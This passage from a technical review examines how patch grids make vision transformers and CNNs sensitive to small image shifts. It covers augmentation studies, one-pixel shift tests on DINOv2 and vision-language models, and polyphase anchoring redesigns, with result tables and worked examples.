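If the position of the grid adds random error, averaging the outputs over several positions should remove some of it. Ercan's method averages over four grid positions half a patch apart and needs no further training. It shifts the image to set each position and fills the border with mirrored pixels. The method raised the scores of DINOv2 and DINOv3 on ADE20K and improved results on street scenes, depth estimation and matching points between photographs.

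| Task and score | Model | One phase | Four phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes after training on GTA5, overlap in % | DINOv3 | 51.94 | 52.76 |
| Street scenes after training on SYNTHIA, overlap in % | DINOv3 | 36.00 | 36.88 |
| Street scenes after training on SYNTHIA, overlap in % | DINOv2 | 32.90 | 33.77 |
| Depth, error (lower is better) | DINOv3 | 0.651 | 0.628 |
| Matching, accuracy in % | DINOv3 | 39.02 | 39.98 |
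| Matching, accuracy in % | DINOv2 | 24.43 | 28.18 |

GTA5 and SYNTHIA are collections of computer-generated street scenes, and the test pictures are real photographs from Cityscapes. The gain on street scenes was proportionally larger near object edges, where one patch often covers two classes. With DINOv3 and training on GTA5, four phases raised the overall overlap by about 1.6% of its value and a score in a five-pixel band around the edges by about 3.2%.

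Averaging several runs of a model on altered pictures often helps, whatever the alteration, so Ercan compared his method with ordinary shift averaging. On Cityscapes with DINOv3, one run gave an overlap of 52.90%. Averaging four runs gave 53.00% with random shifts smaller than a patch, 53.22% with whole-pixel shifts and 53.53% with the four phases. His method therefore beat the best ordinary one by 0.31 points, about half its total gain over a single run.

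Ordinary shifts usually move the grid too, so the 0.31 points measure only the benefit of spacing the phases evenly. The grid's whole effect is probably not much larger than the total gain of 0.63 points, because adding more phases barely helped. Eight phases gave the same 53.53%, and sixteen gave 53.58% but took almost 17 times as long as a single pass.

These results concern outputs for individual pixels, and Ercan notes that such tasks expose the grid more directly than classification does. An averaged gain also does not show how often a single shift changes the output, which is what consistency measures.

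### Overlapping patches

CNN filters usually overlap, and a ViT's patches can be made to overlap too. *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* (2022) widened each patch to include a margin of surrounding pixels. The spacing between patch centers and the number of tokens stayed the same, which avoids the difference in computation that complicates comparisons of 16- and 32-pixel patches. The paper tested three margin widths on DeiT and Swin and found that overlap made the models more robust. The small DeiT, for example, became more robust to noise, contrast changes and JPEG compression. The experiment did not include shifts, so it supports overlap only as a general aid to robustness.

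There is reason to expect overlapping windows to help somewhat under shifts. With separate patches, a bright spot that crosses a boundary passes from one token to the next within a single pixel of movement. If the windows overlap and their weights taper towards the edge, this change is gradual, but the network has to learn such weights. Ercan tried averaging the token vectors from several phases before they entered the transformer, which is equivalent to using a wider, overlapping window without retraining. The overlap score of DINOv3 on Cityscapes fell from 51.94% to 44.48%, probably because the later layers had learned to work with sharper tokens.

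Even well-trained overlapping windows would not change the spacing of the tokens. By the sampling theorem, one sample every 16 pixels preserves only waves at least 32 pixels long. Finer detail aliases unless the first layer filters it out, and a classifier may need that detail to tell similar classes apart.

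## Whether augmentation, more data and larger models remove the fragility

A network with no built-in shift invariance can still learn it if the training pictures show the same kinds of object in many positions. Data augmentation easily supplies such examples by shifting each picture at random during training. Larger training sets and larger networks might have the same effect without any special effort. If these measures work well enough, the patch grid of a ViT and the strides of a CNN would matter only for small networks trained on little data.

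In 2018, Azulay and Weiss judged that more augmentation was only a partial solution for CNNs. In 2022, Gunasekar used different tests and found that strong augmentation almost erased the difference between a CNN and a transformer.

### Five networks on padded photographs

Gunasekar trained five networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 50,000 small training photographs. Three were versions of ResNet-18, a CNN with 11 million parameters. One used batch normalisation, one used group normalisation, and one applied Zhang's blur before reducing resolution. The fourth was CaiT, a ViT variant with 17 million parameters, designed to make deep networks easier to train. The fifth was ResMLP, with 18 million parameters, which cuts the picture into patches but mixes the tokens with fully connected layers instead of attention.

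During training, each photograph sat in the middle of a frame that extended eight pixels beyond it on every side. For the test, Gunasekar moved the photographs to every whole-pixel position in the frame, 17 along each axis, and measured accuracy at each of the 289 positions. The whole photograph stayed inside the frame at every position.

Without augmentation, the batch-normalised ResNet-18 correctly classified 90.9% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures when they were centred and 81.8% at the worst position. A total shift of only two pixels, horizontal plus vertical, could lower accuracy by more than 5%. For CaiT and ResMLP, accuracy could fall by 30 to 50 points at the worst position, and a shift of one or two pixels was enough to cause a large drop. Convolution was therefore an advantage for networks that had never seen a shifted picture.

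Batch normalisation, as well as strides, contributed to the CNN's loss of accuracy. With group normalisation instead, accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 88.0%. Batch normalisation rescales the feature maps with statistics collected from the training pictures, and these no longer fit when the objects move away from the centre. Yung and colleagues had seen a similar benefit from normalising each picture separately.

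Gunasekar then compared several kinds of augmentation. Basic augmentation mirrored pictures at random and shifted them by up to four pixels each way. Strong augmentation added random distortions and colour changes, erased rectangles and blended pairs of pictures. Another version was strong augmentation without anything that resembles a shift, including crops and shears. The table gives percentage accuracy on centred CIFAR-10 pictures.

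| Augmentation | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 with blur | CaiT | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 92.6 | 77.6 | 80.0 |
| Basic | 96.1 | 95.6 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| Strong, without shifts | 96.4 | 97.0 | 95.1 | 91.9 |
| Strong | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.3 | 96.0 |

Basic augmentation was enough to make the CNNs robust to shifts. The group-normalised ResNet-18 scored 96.0% in the centre and 95.6% at its worst position. CaiT and ResMLP also became much more robust, but remained about eight points less accurate than the CNNs. Under strong augmentation, ResNet-18 and CaiT were almost equally accurate and lost very little at any position. They were also close on CIFAR-100, at 83.0% and 82.5%. ResMLP began to fall behind once the horizontal and vertical shifts totalled more than 10 or 12 pixels.

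In Gunasekar's experiment, the version of the augmentation without shifts raised CaiT's accuracy to 95.1%, from 87.7% with basic augmentation, but did not make it much more robust to shifts. This result complicates the trend Gruver and colleagues found across 410 classifiers, in which more accurate models were more stable. Standard ImageNet training includes random crops, so most of those models, unlike CaiT here, had also been trained on shifted pictures.

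### Why small crops helped with larger shifts

The training crops moved pictures by at most four pixels each way, but the networks stayed accurate under shifts of eight. Gunasekar calls this "meta generalization". Crops that moved pictures by only one pixel made the CNNs almost perfectly robust over the whole range of shifts. Training with shifts of one or two pixels also improved CaiT and ResMLP, but larger crop shifts helped them further.

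Gunasekar does not give a mechanism, but the arithmetic of the experiment suggests one. One original pixel becomes 4⅔ pixels at the network's input, where CaiT cuts the enlarged picture into patches 16 pixels wide. Shifts of zero to four original pixels in either direction therefore put the patch grid at nine different offsets from the photograph:

$$0,\; 2,\; 2\tfrac23,\; 4\tfrac23,\; 6\tfrac23,\; 9\tfrac13,\; 11\tfrac13,\; 13\tfrac13,\; 14 .$$

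A shift of five original pixels is 23⅓ input pixels, or one patch and 7⅓ pixels. The nearest within-patch offset seen in training is 6⅔ pixels, two thirds of a pixel away. Every shift of five to eight pixels, in either direction, is equally close to an offset seen in training. The larger shifts therefore give the transformer almost no new kinds of patch, but they do put the patches in new places. An eight-pixel shift moves the object by 2⅓ patches, while training moved it by at most 1⅙.

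With one-pixel crops, the grid takes only three offsets (0, 4⅔ and 11⅓), which leaves gaps of up to 6⅔ pixels. This may be why the transformer kept benefiting from larger crops. A CNN applies the same filters everywhere and has no position embeddings, so what it learns about an object in one place mostly carries over to another. It only has to learn how its strides change the result, and a few examples may be enough for that.

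A test with larger pictures is consistent with this account. Gunasekar put 64-pixel photographs from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, into a 96-pixel frame and moved them by up to 16 pixels in each direction. The training crops again shifted images by at most four pixels. The CNNs remained robust throughout. CaiT's accuracy held until the horizontal and vertical movements added up to about 20 pixels, and ResMLP's until about 14, out of a possible 32. Four-pixel crops still spread CaiT's grid over nine offsets, no more than 2⅓ pixels apart, so it probably failed at larger distances because the tokens were in new positions. Augmentation had made it more tolerant of the patch grid than of changes in position.

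### What accuracy can hide

Gunasekar tested one network of each non-convolutional kind on small data sets and trained each for 1,600 epochs. The smallest shift at the network's input was 4⅔ pixels for the CIFAR photographs and 2⅓ pixels for TinyImageNet, so the experiment does not show how the networks respond to the one-pixel shifts that Azulay and Weiss used. It also measured accuracy, which can stay the same even when the predicted labels of individual images change.

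Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, set out the relation between the two in a study of damaged and re-photographed pictures. Let $h$ be the share of pictures that are right before a change and wrong after it, $r$ the share that go from wrong to right, and $w$ the share that go from one wrong label to another. If accuracy is $a_0$ before the change and $a_1$ after it, then

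$$a_0 - a_1 = h - r, \qquad F = h + r + w,$$

where $F$ is the share of pictures whose label changes. New errors and corrections cancel in the first formula but add up in the second.

A very accurate network leaves little room for such cancellation. The group-normalised ResNet-18 with basic augmentation misclassified 4.0% of centred pictures and 4.4% at its worst position, so moving the pictures between these positions changed at most 8.4% of the predicted labels. On CIFAR-100, where even the best networks misclassify about one picture in six, far more predictions could change with the same accuracy curve.

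### One-pixel shifts of large pretrained models

Gunasekar suggested that on very large data sets robustness might come from the amount of data itself, but did not test this. Shifman and Weiss tested it using two networks as examples of training at scale: OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, whose training set was drawn from more than a billion images. The other four networks in their comparison had standard supervised training on ImageNet.

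The table gives the results for crop-shifts of one pixel, in per cent. The columns headed "neighbour" report the stricter test on internal vectors.

| Model | Accuracy | Label, random shift | Label, worst case | Neighbour, random shift | Neighbour, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT | 76.25 | – | – | 71.02 | 37.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.74 | 94.50 | 86.45 | 75.96 | 46.33 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.29 | 96.10 | 89.79 | 83.09 | 59.16 |
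| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47 | 97.92 | 94.35 | 86.33 | 65.58 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33 | 94.44 | 85.37 | 81.98 | 57.01 |
| DINOv2 | 84.11 | 97.60 | 93.45 | 84.77 | 62.42 |

The accuracy figures for the plain ViT and OpenCLIP come from classifying each picture by a vote among the most similar labelled pictures. Shifman and Weiss give the sizes of the two ConvNeXts (about 29 and 198 million parameters) but not of the plain ViT, OpenCLIP or DINOv2. DINOv2 models range from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, all with 14-pixel patches. OpenCLIP models have patches of 14, 16 or 32 pixels. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that a ViT was clearly less robust with 32-pixel patches than with 16-pixel ones, so OpenCLIP's result is hard to interpret without knowing its patch size.

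ConvNeXt-L and DINOv2 are the best pair for comparing the two families because their accuracies differ by less than a point. In the worst case, ConvNeXt-L kept 94.35% of its labels and DINOv2 kept 93.45%. That gap is nine of the 1,000 test pictures and could easily be due to chance. ConvNeXt-L also led on the other three scores at every shift size from one to nine pixels, by between 0.3 and 5 points. These leads all come from the same 1,000 pictures, so together they are not much stronger evidence than a single lead. But they do not support the idea that a transformer trained on a vast collection is more stable than a good CNN trained on 1.28 million pictures.

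Scale helped within each family. An adversary could change the label of 10.2% of pictures for ConvNeXt-T but 5.7% for ConvNeXt-L, which has about seven times as many parameters. DINOv2 scored 25 points higher than the plain ViT on the worst-case neighbour test, although the two may differ in size and patch width as well as in training. Yet an adversary could still change DINOv2's nearest neighbour for 38% of pictures by moving the picture a single pixel. The figure was only 10% for a CNN redesigned to suppress aliasing, despite its accuracy of 74.9%.

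The neighbour test is severe because a tiny change in the vector can swap two of the 1,300 candidate pictures if they are almost equally close. Shifman and Weiss show an example in which DINOv2 retrieved neighbours for 1,024 crops of one photograph of a baby with a lens cap. Its choice alternated among four training pictures, all of which resembled the query. The vector still described the picture sensibly, but an application that relies on the exact match, such as a search for duplicates, would give different results for different crops.

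The label scores measure changes that matter to more users, and they depend strongly on how hard the images are to classify. Shifman and Weiss repeated the label test on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because earlier classifiers got them wrong, and DINOv2's labels were less stable there than on ordinary ImageNet images.

Shifman and Weiss also plot the probability DINOv2 assigns to the true label as the crop moves across individual photographs. For pictures of a black widow spider, a water bottle and a Yorkshire terrier, this probability rises and falls repeatedly, which they attribute to the non-overlapping patches. The three pictures are selected examples, so they cannot show how common the pattern is, but they suggest that even a very well-trained ViT does not fully cancel the effect of its patch grid on natural photographs.

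### Why good averages leave many pictures exposed

Training with random crops minimises the average error over pictures and shifts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell\big(f(T_\delta x),y\big)\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong the prediction is. A picture that the network misclassifies under 2% of shifts adds only 2% of its possible error to this average, so training has little reason to correct it. An adversary who can choose the shift needs only one failure.

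A picture is vulnerable if at least one shift can change its label. The average proportion of shifts that change a vulnerable picture's label is the share of labels that change under a random shift divided by the share that change under the worst one. The table applies this calculation to the label scores of Shifman and Weiss, in per cent.

| Model | Vulnerable pictures, 1 px | Shifts that succeed against them | Vulnerable pictures, 9 px | Shifts that succeed against them |
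|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.6 | 41 | 30.2 | 28 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.2 | 38 | 24.8 | 29 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 5.7 | 37 | 14.4 | 26 |
| OpenCLIP | 14.6 | 38 | 34.8 | 27 |
| DINOv2 | 6.6 | 37 | 15.8 | 26 |

Better models have fewer vulnerable pictures, but the proportion of shifts that succeed on a vulnerable picture is nearly the same for every model. CNNs and transformers do not differ in this respect, which is some evidence against ViTs having a much worse worst case than CNNs with the same average, at least for labels and crop-shifts. For all five models, however, the average understates how many pictures are vulnerable. At nine pixels, a random shift changed only 4.1% of DINOv2's labels, but almost one picture in six had at least one shift that changed its label.

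More training passes alone are unlikely to close this gap. In Gunasekar's experiment, each picture had 81 possible crop positions and appeared 1,600 times, so the network saw it about 20 times in each position. ImageNet recipes also vary the size and shape of the crop, and typically show each picture a few hundred times, so the network sees only a tiny sample of the possible crops and must generalise to the rest.

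The training objective probably matters more than the number of crops. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, training on random movements hardly raised a CNN's worst-case accuracy, while training on the worst of ten random movements raised it by more than 20 points. DINOv2's training already rewards the network for giving matching outputs to different crops of the same picture, so a lack of training on crops doesn't explain why its neighbours are unstable. But that reward is also an average, and it encourages similar vectors without requiring identical ones.

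### Vision-language models of 2025 and 2026

Most shift tests on recent models involve vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted pictures circularly to the left or right by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels. They used NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 simple questions, each paired with pictures that require different answers, but tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on only the first 560 pictures. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) applied the same eight shifts to newer models on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test, and counted the option the model rated most probable as its answer. The table gives both sets of results in per cent.

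| Study | Model | Answers changed by a single shift | Pictures with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 | 11 |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | InternVL | 5 | 14 |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6 | 17 |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8 | 24 |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 17 |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | GPT-4o | 8 | 19 |
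| Wani and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.2 | 16.8 |
| Wani and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 9.7 | 22.9 |
| Wani and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | 14.5 | 35.5 |

The gap between average and worst case appears here too. A single shift rarely changed an answer, but trying eight shifts changed at least one answer for between a ninth and a third of the pictures. In one example from Rosenfeld and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, and "no" after the picture was shifted by two pixels. The probability of "yes" changed by a large amount, so the new answer was not just the result of a small change near the boundary between the two answers.

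In 27,944 trials with Qwen3-VL-2B, Wani and colleagues counted 694 answers that went from right to wrong ($h$ = 2.5% in the notation of Wei and colleagues) and 618 that went from wrong to right ($r$ = 2.2%). Accuracy therefore fell by only 0.3 points, although 6.2% of the answers changed.

Larger models were not consistently more stable. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had fewer unstable pictures than the 3B version, in line with the trend among classifiers. But Gemma-3-12B had far more unstable pictures than Gemma-3-4B, although it was more accurate (53% against 47%). The two Gemma models share the same image encoder, so the difference between them must arise in the language model or in how it uses the encoder's output. The result is not evidence that larger encoders are less stable.

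Some of the instability reflects the model's uncertainty about the question. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of all NaturalBench questions correctly, but 88% of those for which its answer stayed the same under every visual change they tried, including rotations and changes of size. On SEED-Bench, shifts changed at least one answer for 31% of the pictures when the question required counting or reading text, and for 14% when it concerned the scene as a whole. Counting and reading depend on small details, which patch boundaries affect most.

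Changes other than shifts also flip answers. In a small supplementary test on 100 pictures, Wani and colleagues found that blurring changed 8.0% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers and ordinary image compression changed 7.4%, though neither moves anything in the picture. The patch grid may therefore account for little of the model's sensitivity. The circular shifts also add a seam to the picture, and each model rescales its input differently, so a 16-pixel shift is not equivalent across models. LLaVA-1.5, for example, shrinks pictures to 336 pixels, which reduces the shift of a large picture and may explain part of its good result.

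These tests cannot compare vision transformers with convolutional networks, because the open models in the table all use transformer encoders, and OpenAI and Google have not published the designs of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models are now out of date, and no one appears to have repeated the tests on the leading models of late 2026.

### Newer image encoders on their own

The encoders in these systems are also widely used for other purposes, and their stability could differ from that of the systems' answers. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) found that the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B appears to retain information about rotated pictures that is later lost in the language model. If the same happens with shifts, the flip rates above overstate the encoder's instability.

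*RADIO1D* (2026) lists Qwen3-VL among the systems built on SigLIP 2, an encoder that Google released in 2025, so results for Qwen3-VL are indirect evidence about SigLIP 2. The 16.8% of pictures that were unstable for Qwen3-VL-2B is a combined result for SigLIP 2 and a small language model, and it cannot be divided between them.

*What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2 without a language model. It shifted pictures circularly, computed their features, moved the features back and used a simple linear classifier to assign each region to an object class. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 76.2% without a shift and 76.0% with one. A feature map can be moved back exactly only if the shift is a whole number of patches, so the test probably changed the tokens' positions but not their contents. The result suggests that DINOv2 copes well with tokens in new places, whereas CaiT did not when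 tokens moved large distances on TinyImageNet. The test does not cover the smaller shifts that change what each token contains.

The closest evidence for DINOv3 is the small gain that Ercan obtained by averaging over positions of the patch grid, but this does not measure how often a small shift would change a label. No one appears to have run Shifman and Weiss's test, or any similar test of label consistency, on DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, although their code is public and the test needs only pretrained weights and 1,000 images.

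## Transformers redesigned to ignore whole-pixel shifts

Training on shifted images makes a classifier more stable, but shifting an image can still change its predicted label. Several groups have instead redesigned the network so that no whole-pixel circular shift can change its output. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) introduced this idea for CNNs in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*. A layer with a stride of two keeps every second position and always starts from the first, although the positions it discards would work just as well. Their method instead chooses the starting point based on the content of the feature map.

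### Letting the picture place the grid

There are $s$ ways to keep every $s$-th value of a row $x$, one for each starting point. Engineers call the results polyphase components:

$$x_k(n) = x(sn+k), \qquad k = 0,\dots,s-1.$$

Sampling a picture with stride $s$ divides it into $s^2$ possible components, each made of values $s$ pixels apart in both directions. There are 4 components for a stride of two and 256 for patches 16 pixels wide. A circular shift reorders the components and may move the values within each one, but it creates no new components. A selection rule that ignores order therefore picks the same values before and after the shift. Chaman and Dokmanić keep the component with the largest norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values.

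A transformer cannot drop the other components, because the patch embedding uses every pixel of a patch. Ding and colleagues therefore use the norms only to position the grid. Their algorithm, polyphase anchoring, finds the strongest component and shifts the image circularly until that component occupies the top-left pixel of every patch. The model then applies the usual patch embedding.

For example, with patches of four pixels, the row 0 0 0 9 5 0 0 0 has four components, (0, 5), (0, 0), (0, 0) and (9, 0), with norms 5, 0, 0 and 9. The strongest one starts at the fourth pixel, so the algorithm rolls the row three places to the left. The patches are then [9 5 0 0] and [0 0 0 0], and with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 the tokens are 9 + 10 = 19 and 0. The table repeats the calculation for circular shifts to the right.

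| Shift | Row | Norms of the components | Roll to the left | Patches | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 9 5 0 0 0 | 5, 0, 0, 9 | 3 | [9 5 0 0] [0 0 0 0] | 19, 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 9 5 0 0 | 9, 5, 0, 0 | 0 | [0 0 0 0] [9 5 0 0] | 0, 19 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 9 5 0 | 0, 9, 5, 0 | 1 | [0 0 0 0] [9 5 0 0] | 0, 19 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 9 5 | 0, 0, 9, 5 | 2 | [0 0 0 0] [9 5 0 0] | 0, 19 |
| 4 | 5 0 0 0 0 0 0 9 | 5, 0, 0, 9 | 3 | [0 0 0 0] [9 5 0 0] | 0, 19 |

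The fixed grid gave five different pairs of tokens for the same five rows. Here the tokens are always 19 and 0, and only their order changes.

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues apply the rule to the tokens instead of the pixels. They compute the tokens for every possible starting point and keep the set with the largest norm. In the example the four sets are (36, 5), (47, 0), (33, 0) and (19, 0), so the method keeps 47 and 0 after any circular shift. This takes more computation than anchoring because it amounts to running the patch embedding with a stride of one.

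They also prove that the method is exact. A circular shift does only two things: it changes which starting point produces each possible set of tokens, and it shifts the tokens within each set. A score that ignores token order therefore has the same maximum and selects the same set.

The proof makes no assumption about the weights, and Chaman and Dokmanić did measure 100% consistency in untrained CNNs. The proof does need a single winner, because the choice is undetermined when two components have equal norms. Such ties are rare in photographs. In two of Chaman and Dokmanić's CNNs, which also blurred the feature maps, ties affected 2 and 10 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures.

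### Positions, windows, merging and pooling

Anchoring leaves the tokens in a different order after a shift, and several later parts of a transformer depend on that order. Ding and colleagues replace the absolute position embeddings with a depthwise convolution, which runs a separate small filter over each channel of the token map. Each filter combines a token with its neighbours in the same way at every position, so the output shifts with the tokens. Circular padding, which fills in missing neighbours at one edge with tokens from the opposite edge, makes this hold for tokens that wrap around too.

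Rojas-Gomez and colleagues keep relative position embeddings but measure offsets as if the tokens were arranged in a circle. In a row of four tokens, a circular shift that wraps one token around can change an offset from −3 to +1. Both now count as 1, so the model adds the same learned number. This also shrinks the table of learned numbers from $2M-1$ entries to $M$ for $M$ tokens.

Attention windows need the same treatment as patches. Ding and colleagues run the anchoring algorithm on the token map with the window's width as the stride, and do the same before subsampled attention. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues instead compare the possible ways of dividing the tokens into windows. They average the token norms in each window and choose the division whose list of averages has the largest norm. Suppose tokens a, b, c and d have norms 1, 5, 4 and 2, and each window holds two tokens. The windows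 {a b} and {c d} have averages of 3 and 3, while {b c} and {d a} have averages of 4.5 and 1.5. The sums are equal, but the second list has the larger Euclidean norm (4.7 against 4.2), so the network uses {b c} and {d a}. After a circular shift the order is d a b c, and the network chooses the same two windows.

Swin's patch merging is a strided convolution, so Rojas-Gomez and colleagues replace its fixed stride with Chaman and Dokmanić's selection rule. They also add a blur, which tends to improve accuracy but is not required for the guarantee. At the end, the classifier needs an output that does not depend on token order, such as the average over all tokens.

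The guarantee requires all of these changes. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues removed them one at a time from a Swin-T trained on CIFAR-10. Consistency under circular shifts fell from 100% to 96.3% without the adaptive patch grid, 95.6% without the adaptive windows and 94.6% without the adaptive merging, compared with 83.3% for the unmodified Swin-T. Removing the patch grid had the smallest effect, but the test understates its role because the photographs had been enlarged sevenfold. Each of Swin's four-pixel patches therefore covered less than one original pixel, leaving little fine detail for the grid to cut.

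### Plain ViTs and Twins with anchoring

Ding and colleagues trained anchored versions of their two plain ViTs and Twins, with the same settings and augmentation as the originals. The table gives the results in per cent. "Worst of 30" is accuracy when an adversary picks the most harmful of 30 shifts of up to 15 pixels for each of 2,000 pictures. The random affine changes in the last column can combine shifts, rotations, rescaling and shears.

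| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Accuracy, random shift | Accuracy, worst of 30 | Accuracy, random affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 75.52 | 86.61 | 74.98 | 53.80 | 69.85 |
| ViT-S, anchored | 76.37 | 100 | 76.37 | 76.20 | 69.54 |
| ViT-B | 73.85 | 85.60 | 73.01 | 53.20 | 68.64 |
| ViT-B, anchored | 74.62 | 100 | 74.62 | 74.40 | 70.46 |
| Twins-B | 80.57 | 91.25 | 79.90 | 62.40 | 75.88 |
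| Twins-B, anchored | 80.59 | 100 | 80.59 | 80.78 | 76.12 |

Anchoring produces by far the largest gains in the worst-case column. Random shifts lowered the ordinary ViT-S's accuracy by half a point, while the worst of 30 shifts lowered it by more than 21 points. Anchoring removed nearly all of that larger loss. In the weaker version of the attack, with one shift per batch, ViT-S scored 68.90% and the anchored version scored 76.02%.

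One entry looks like a mistake, because the anchored Twins scores 80.78% in both versions of the attack, and a test on 2,000 pictures can only produce multiples of 0.05%. The error is too small to affect the comparison.

Ding and colleagues also measured how much the raw class scores varied under shifts of up to five pixels. The ordinary models' scores changed for nearly half of the pictures, while the variance was almost zero for the anchored ViT-S and Twins.

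The gains in ordinary accuracy (0.85 points for ViT-S, 0.77 for ViT-B and 0.02 for Twins) are harder to interpret. There were no repeat runs to show how much accuracy varies by chance. The anchored ViTs also have a new position encoding, and a convolution between tokens might help a small ViT even without anchoring. ViT-B was less accurate than the much smaller ViT-S, so the models were not well tuned. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not aim for the highest accuracy.

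Random affine changes lowered accuracy by 5.7 points for the ordinary ViT-S and by 6.8 points for the anchored one. In the other two pairs of models, the anchored version lost slightly less. Invariance to circular shifts thus did not consistently protect against other distortions.

Michaeli and Soudry tested polyphase selection as a rival to their own design, putting it into the convolutional patch embedding of XCiT and training the models for 400 epochs. Accuracy under the worst whole-pixel circular shift of up to six pixels along each axis rose from 50.9% to 68.4% for XCiT-Nano and from 70.9% to 81.3% for XCiT-Small. The higher scores equal the models' accuracy on unmoved pictures, as they must for a perfectly consistent network. But accuracy on unmoved pictures fell from 70.4% to 68.4% for Nano and from 82.0% to 81.3% for Small. The gains in consistency were also much smaller for half-pixel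 shifts. The groups that proposed adaptive transformers mostly report small gains in accuracy on unmoved pictures and their competitors report small losses, so the method probably has little effect on it.

### Four hybrids under circular shifts and crop-shifts

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues rebuilt Swin, SwinV2, CvT and MViTv2 and tested them under circular shifts and crop-shifts, measuring consistency as Zhang does. The table gives their ImageNet results in per cent, with the original model before the arrow and the adaptive one after it. It has two accuracy columns because they trained separate networks for the two kinds of shift.

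| Model | Accuracy, circular test | Consistency, circular shifts | Accuracy, crop test | Consistency, crop-shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 78.50 → 79.35 | 86.68 → 99.98 | 81.18 → 81.60 | 92.41 → 93.24 |
| SwinV2-T | 78.95 → 79.91 | 87.68 → 99.98 | 81.76 → 82.10 | 93.24 → 94.04 |
| CvT-13 | 77.01 → 77.05 | 86.87 → 100 | 81.59 → 81.48 | 92.80 → 93.41 |
| MViTv2-T | 77.36 → 77.46 | 90.03 → 100 | 82.21 → 82.40 | 93.88 → 94.08 |

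The redesign raised consistency by 10 to 13 points under circular shifts, but by 0.2 to 0.8 points under crop-shifts. Adaptive Swin-T gave two crops of the same picture different labels 6.8% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the original, so the redesign removed about a ninth of the disagreements. For MViTv2, it removed about a thirtieth. These results come from single training runs, so the small crop-shift gains could partly reflect chance, although consistency rose in all four cases.

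### Why the guarantee lapses at the border

A crop-shift adds new pixels to the image and removes others, so the polyphase components before and after it differ. Suppose the example row is a window on a longer strip, and the next pixel on the right is 7. Moving the window one pixel to the right gives 0 0 9 5 0 0 0 7. The component that contains the 9 still has the largest norm, 9 against 8.6 for the one that contains 5 and 7. The patches become [9 5 0 0] and [0 7 0 0], and the tokens are 19 and 14. The patch grid has moved with the bright spot, and only the token at the edge is new.

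If the pixel entering at the border is an 8, the component with 5 and 8 has the largest norm, 9.4, so the row rolls by three places and the whole patch grid moves. The patches become [5 0 0 0] and [8 0 0 9], and the tokens are 5 and 44. Neither original token remains. The bright spot is now split between two patches, one of which joins pixels from opposite ends of the row.

For a 224-pixel picture with 16-pixel patches, a sideways crop-shift of one pixel can alter the norms of only 16 of the 256 components, replacing 14 of the 196 positions in each. The chosen component will often stay the same. The choice may still change, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar and the leading components may therefore have nearly equal norms. Longer shifts also affect more components, and a 16-pixel shift affects all 256. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Rojas-Gomez and colleagues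 report how often the chosen grid position changes.

New border pixels affect the other tokens through attention, even if the grid stays aligned with the content. An adaptive hybrid also makes a separate selection for each attention window and merging layer, and a change in any selection regroups the tokens from that point on. Chaman and Dokmanić describe a similar effect in CNNs, where differences at the border grow and spread from layer to layer until they destroy invariance, even in a network that never reduces its resolution.

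Rojas-Gomez and colleagues' results on ADE20K fit this account. Adaptive versions of Swin and SwinV2 gave perfectly consistent pixel labels under circular shifts, compared with 87.3% and 88.2% for the originals. Under crop-shifts, consistency rose only from 93.4% to 93.5% for Swin and from 93.2% to 93.6% for SwinV2. This score excludes boundary pixels, so the remaining disagreements are in the interior of the image.

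The gap between the two kinds of shift was much smaller on CIFAR photographs, where the test fills the vacated edge with zeros. The redesign raised Swin-T's consistency under these shifts from 86.4% to 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.4% to 87.7% on CIFAR-100. Two differences probably explain why these gains were larger than those in the ImageNet crop test. The CIFAR models had trained without shifted pictures, whereas the ImageNet models had trained with strong augmentation that included shifts, so they had already learned much of the stability that the redesign supplies. A border of zeros adds nothing to the norm of a component, so it should disturb the choice of grid less than real picture content does.

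CNNs with polyphase selection have the same weakness. On CIFAR-10, Chaman and Dokmanić's ResNet-18 had a consistency of 100% under circular shifts and 95.1% under shifts with a black border, where the unmodified network scored 90.8%. A ResNet-18 with Zhang's widest blur, which reduces the problem without eliminating it, was less consistent than the polyphase version under circular shifts but matched its 95.1% with the border. Combining the two methods gave 96.3% with the border.

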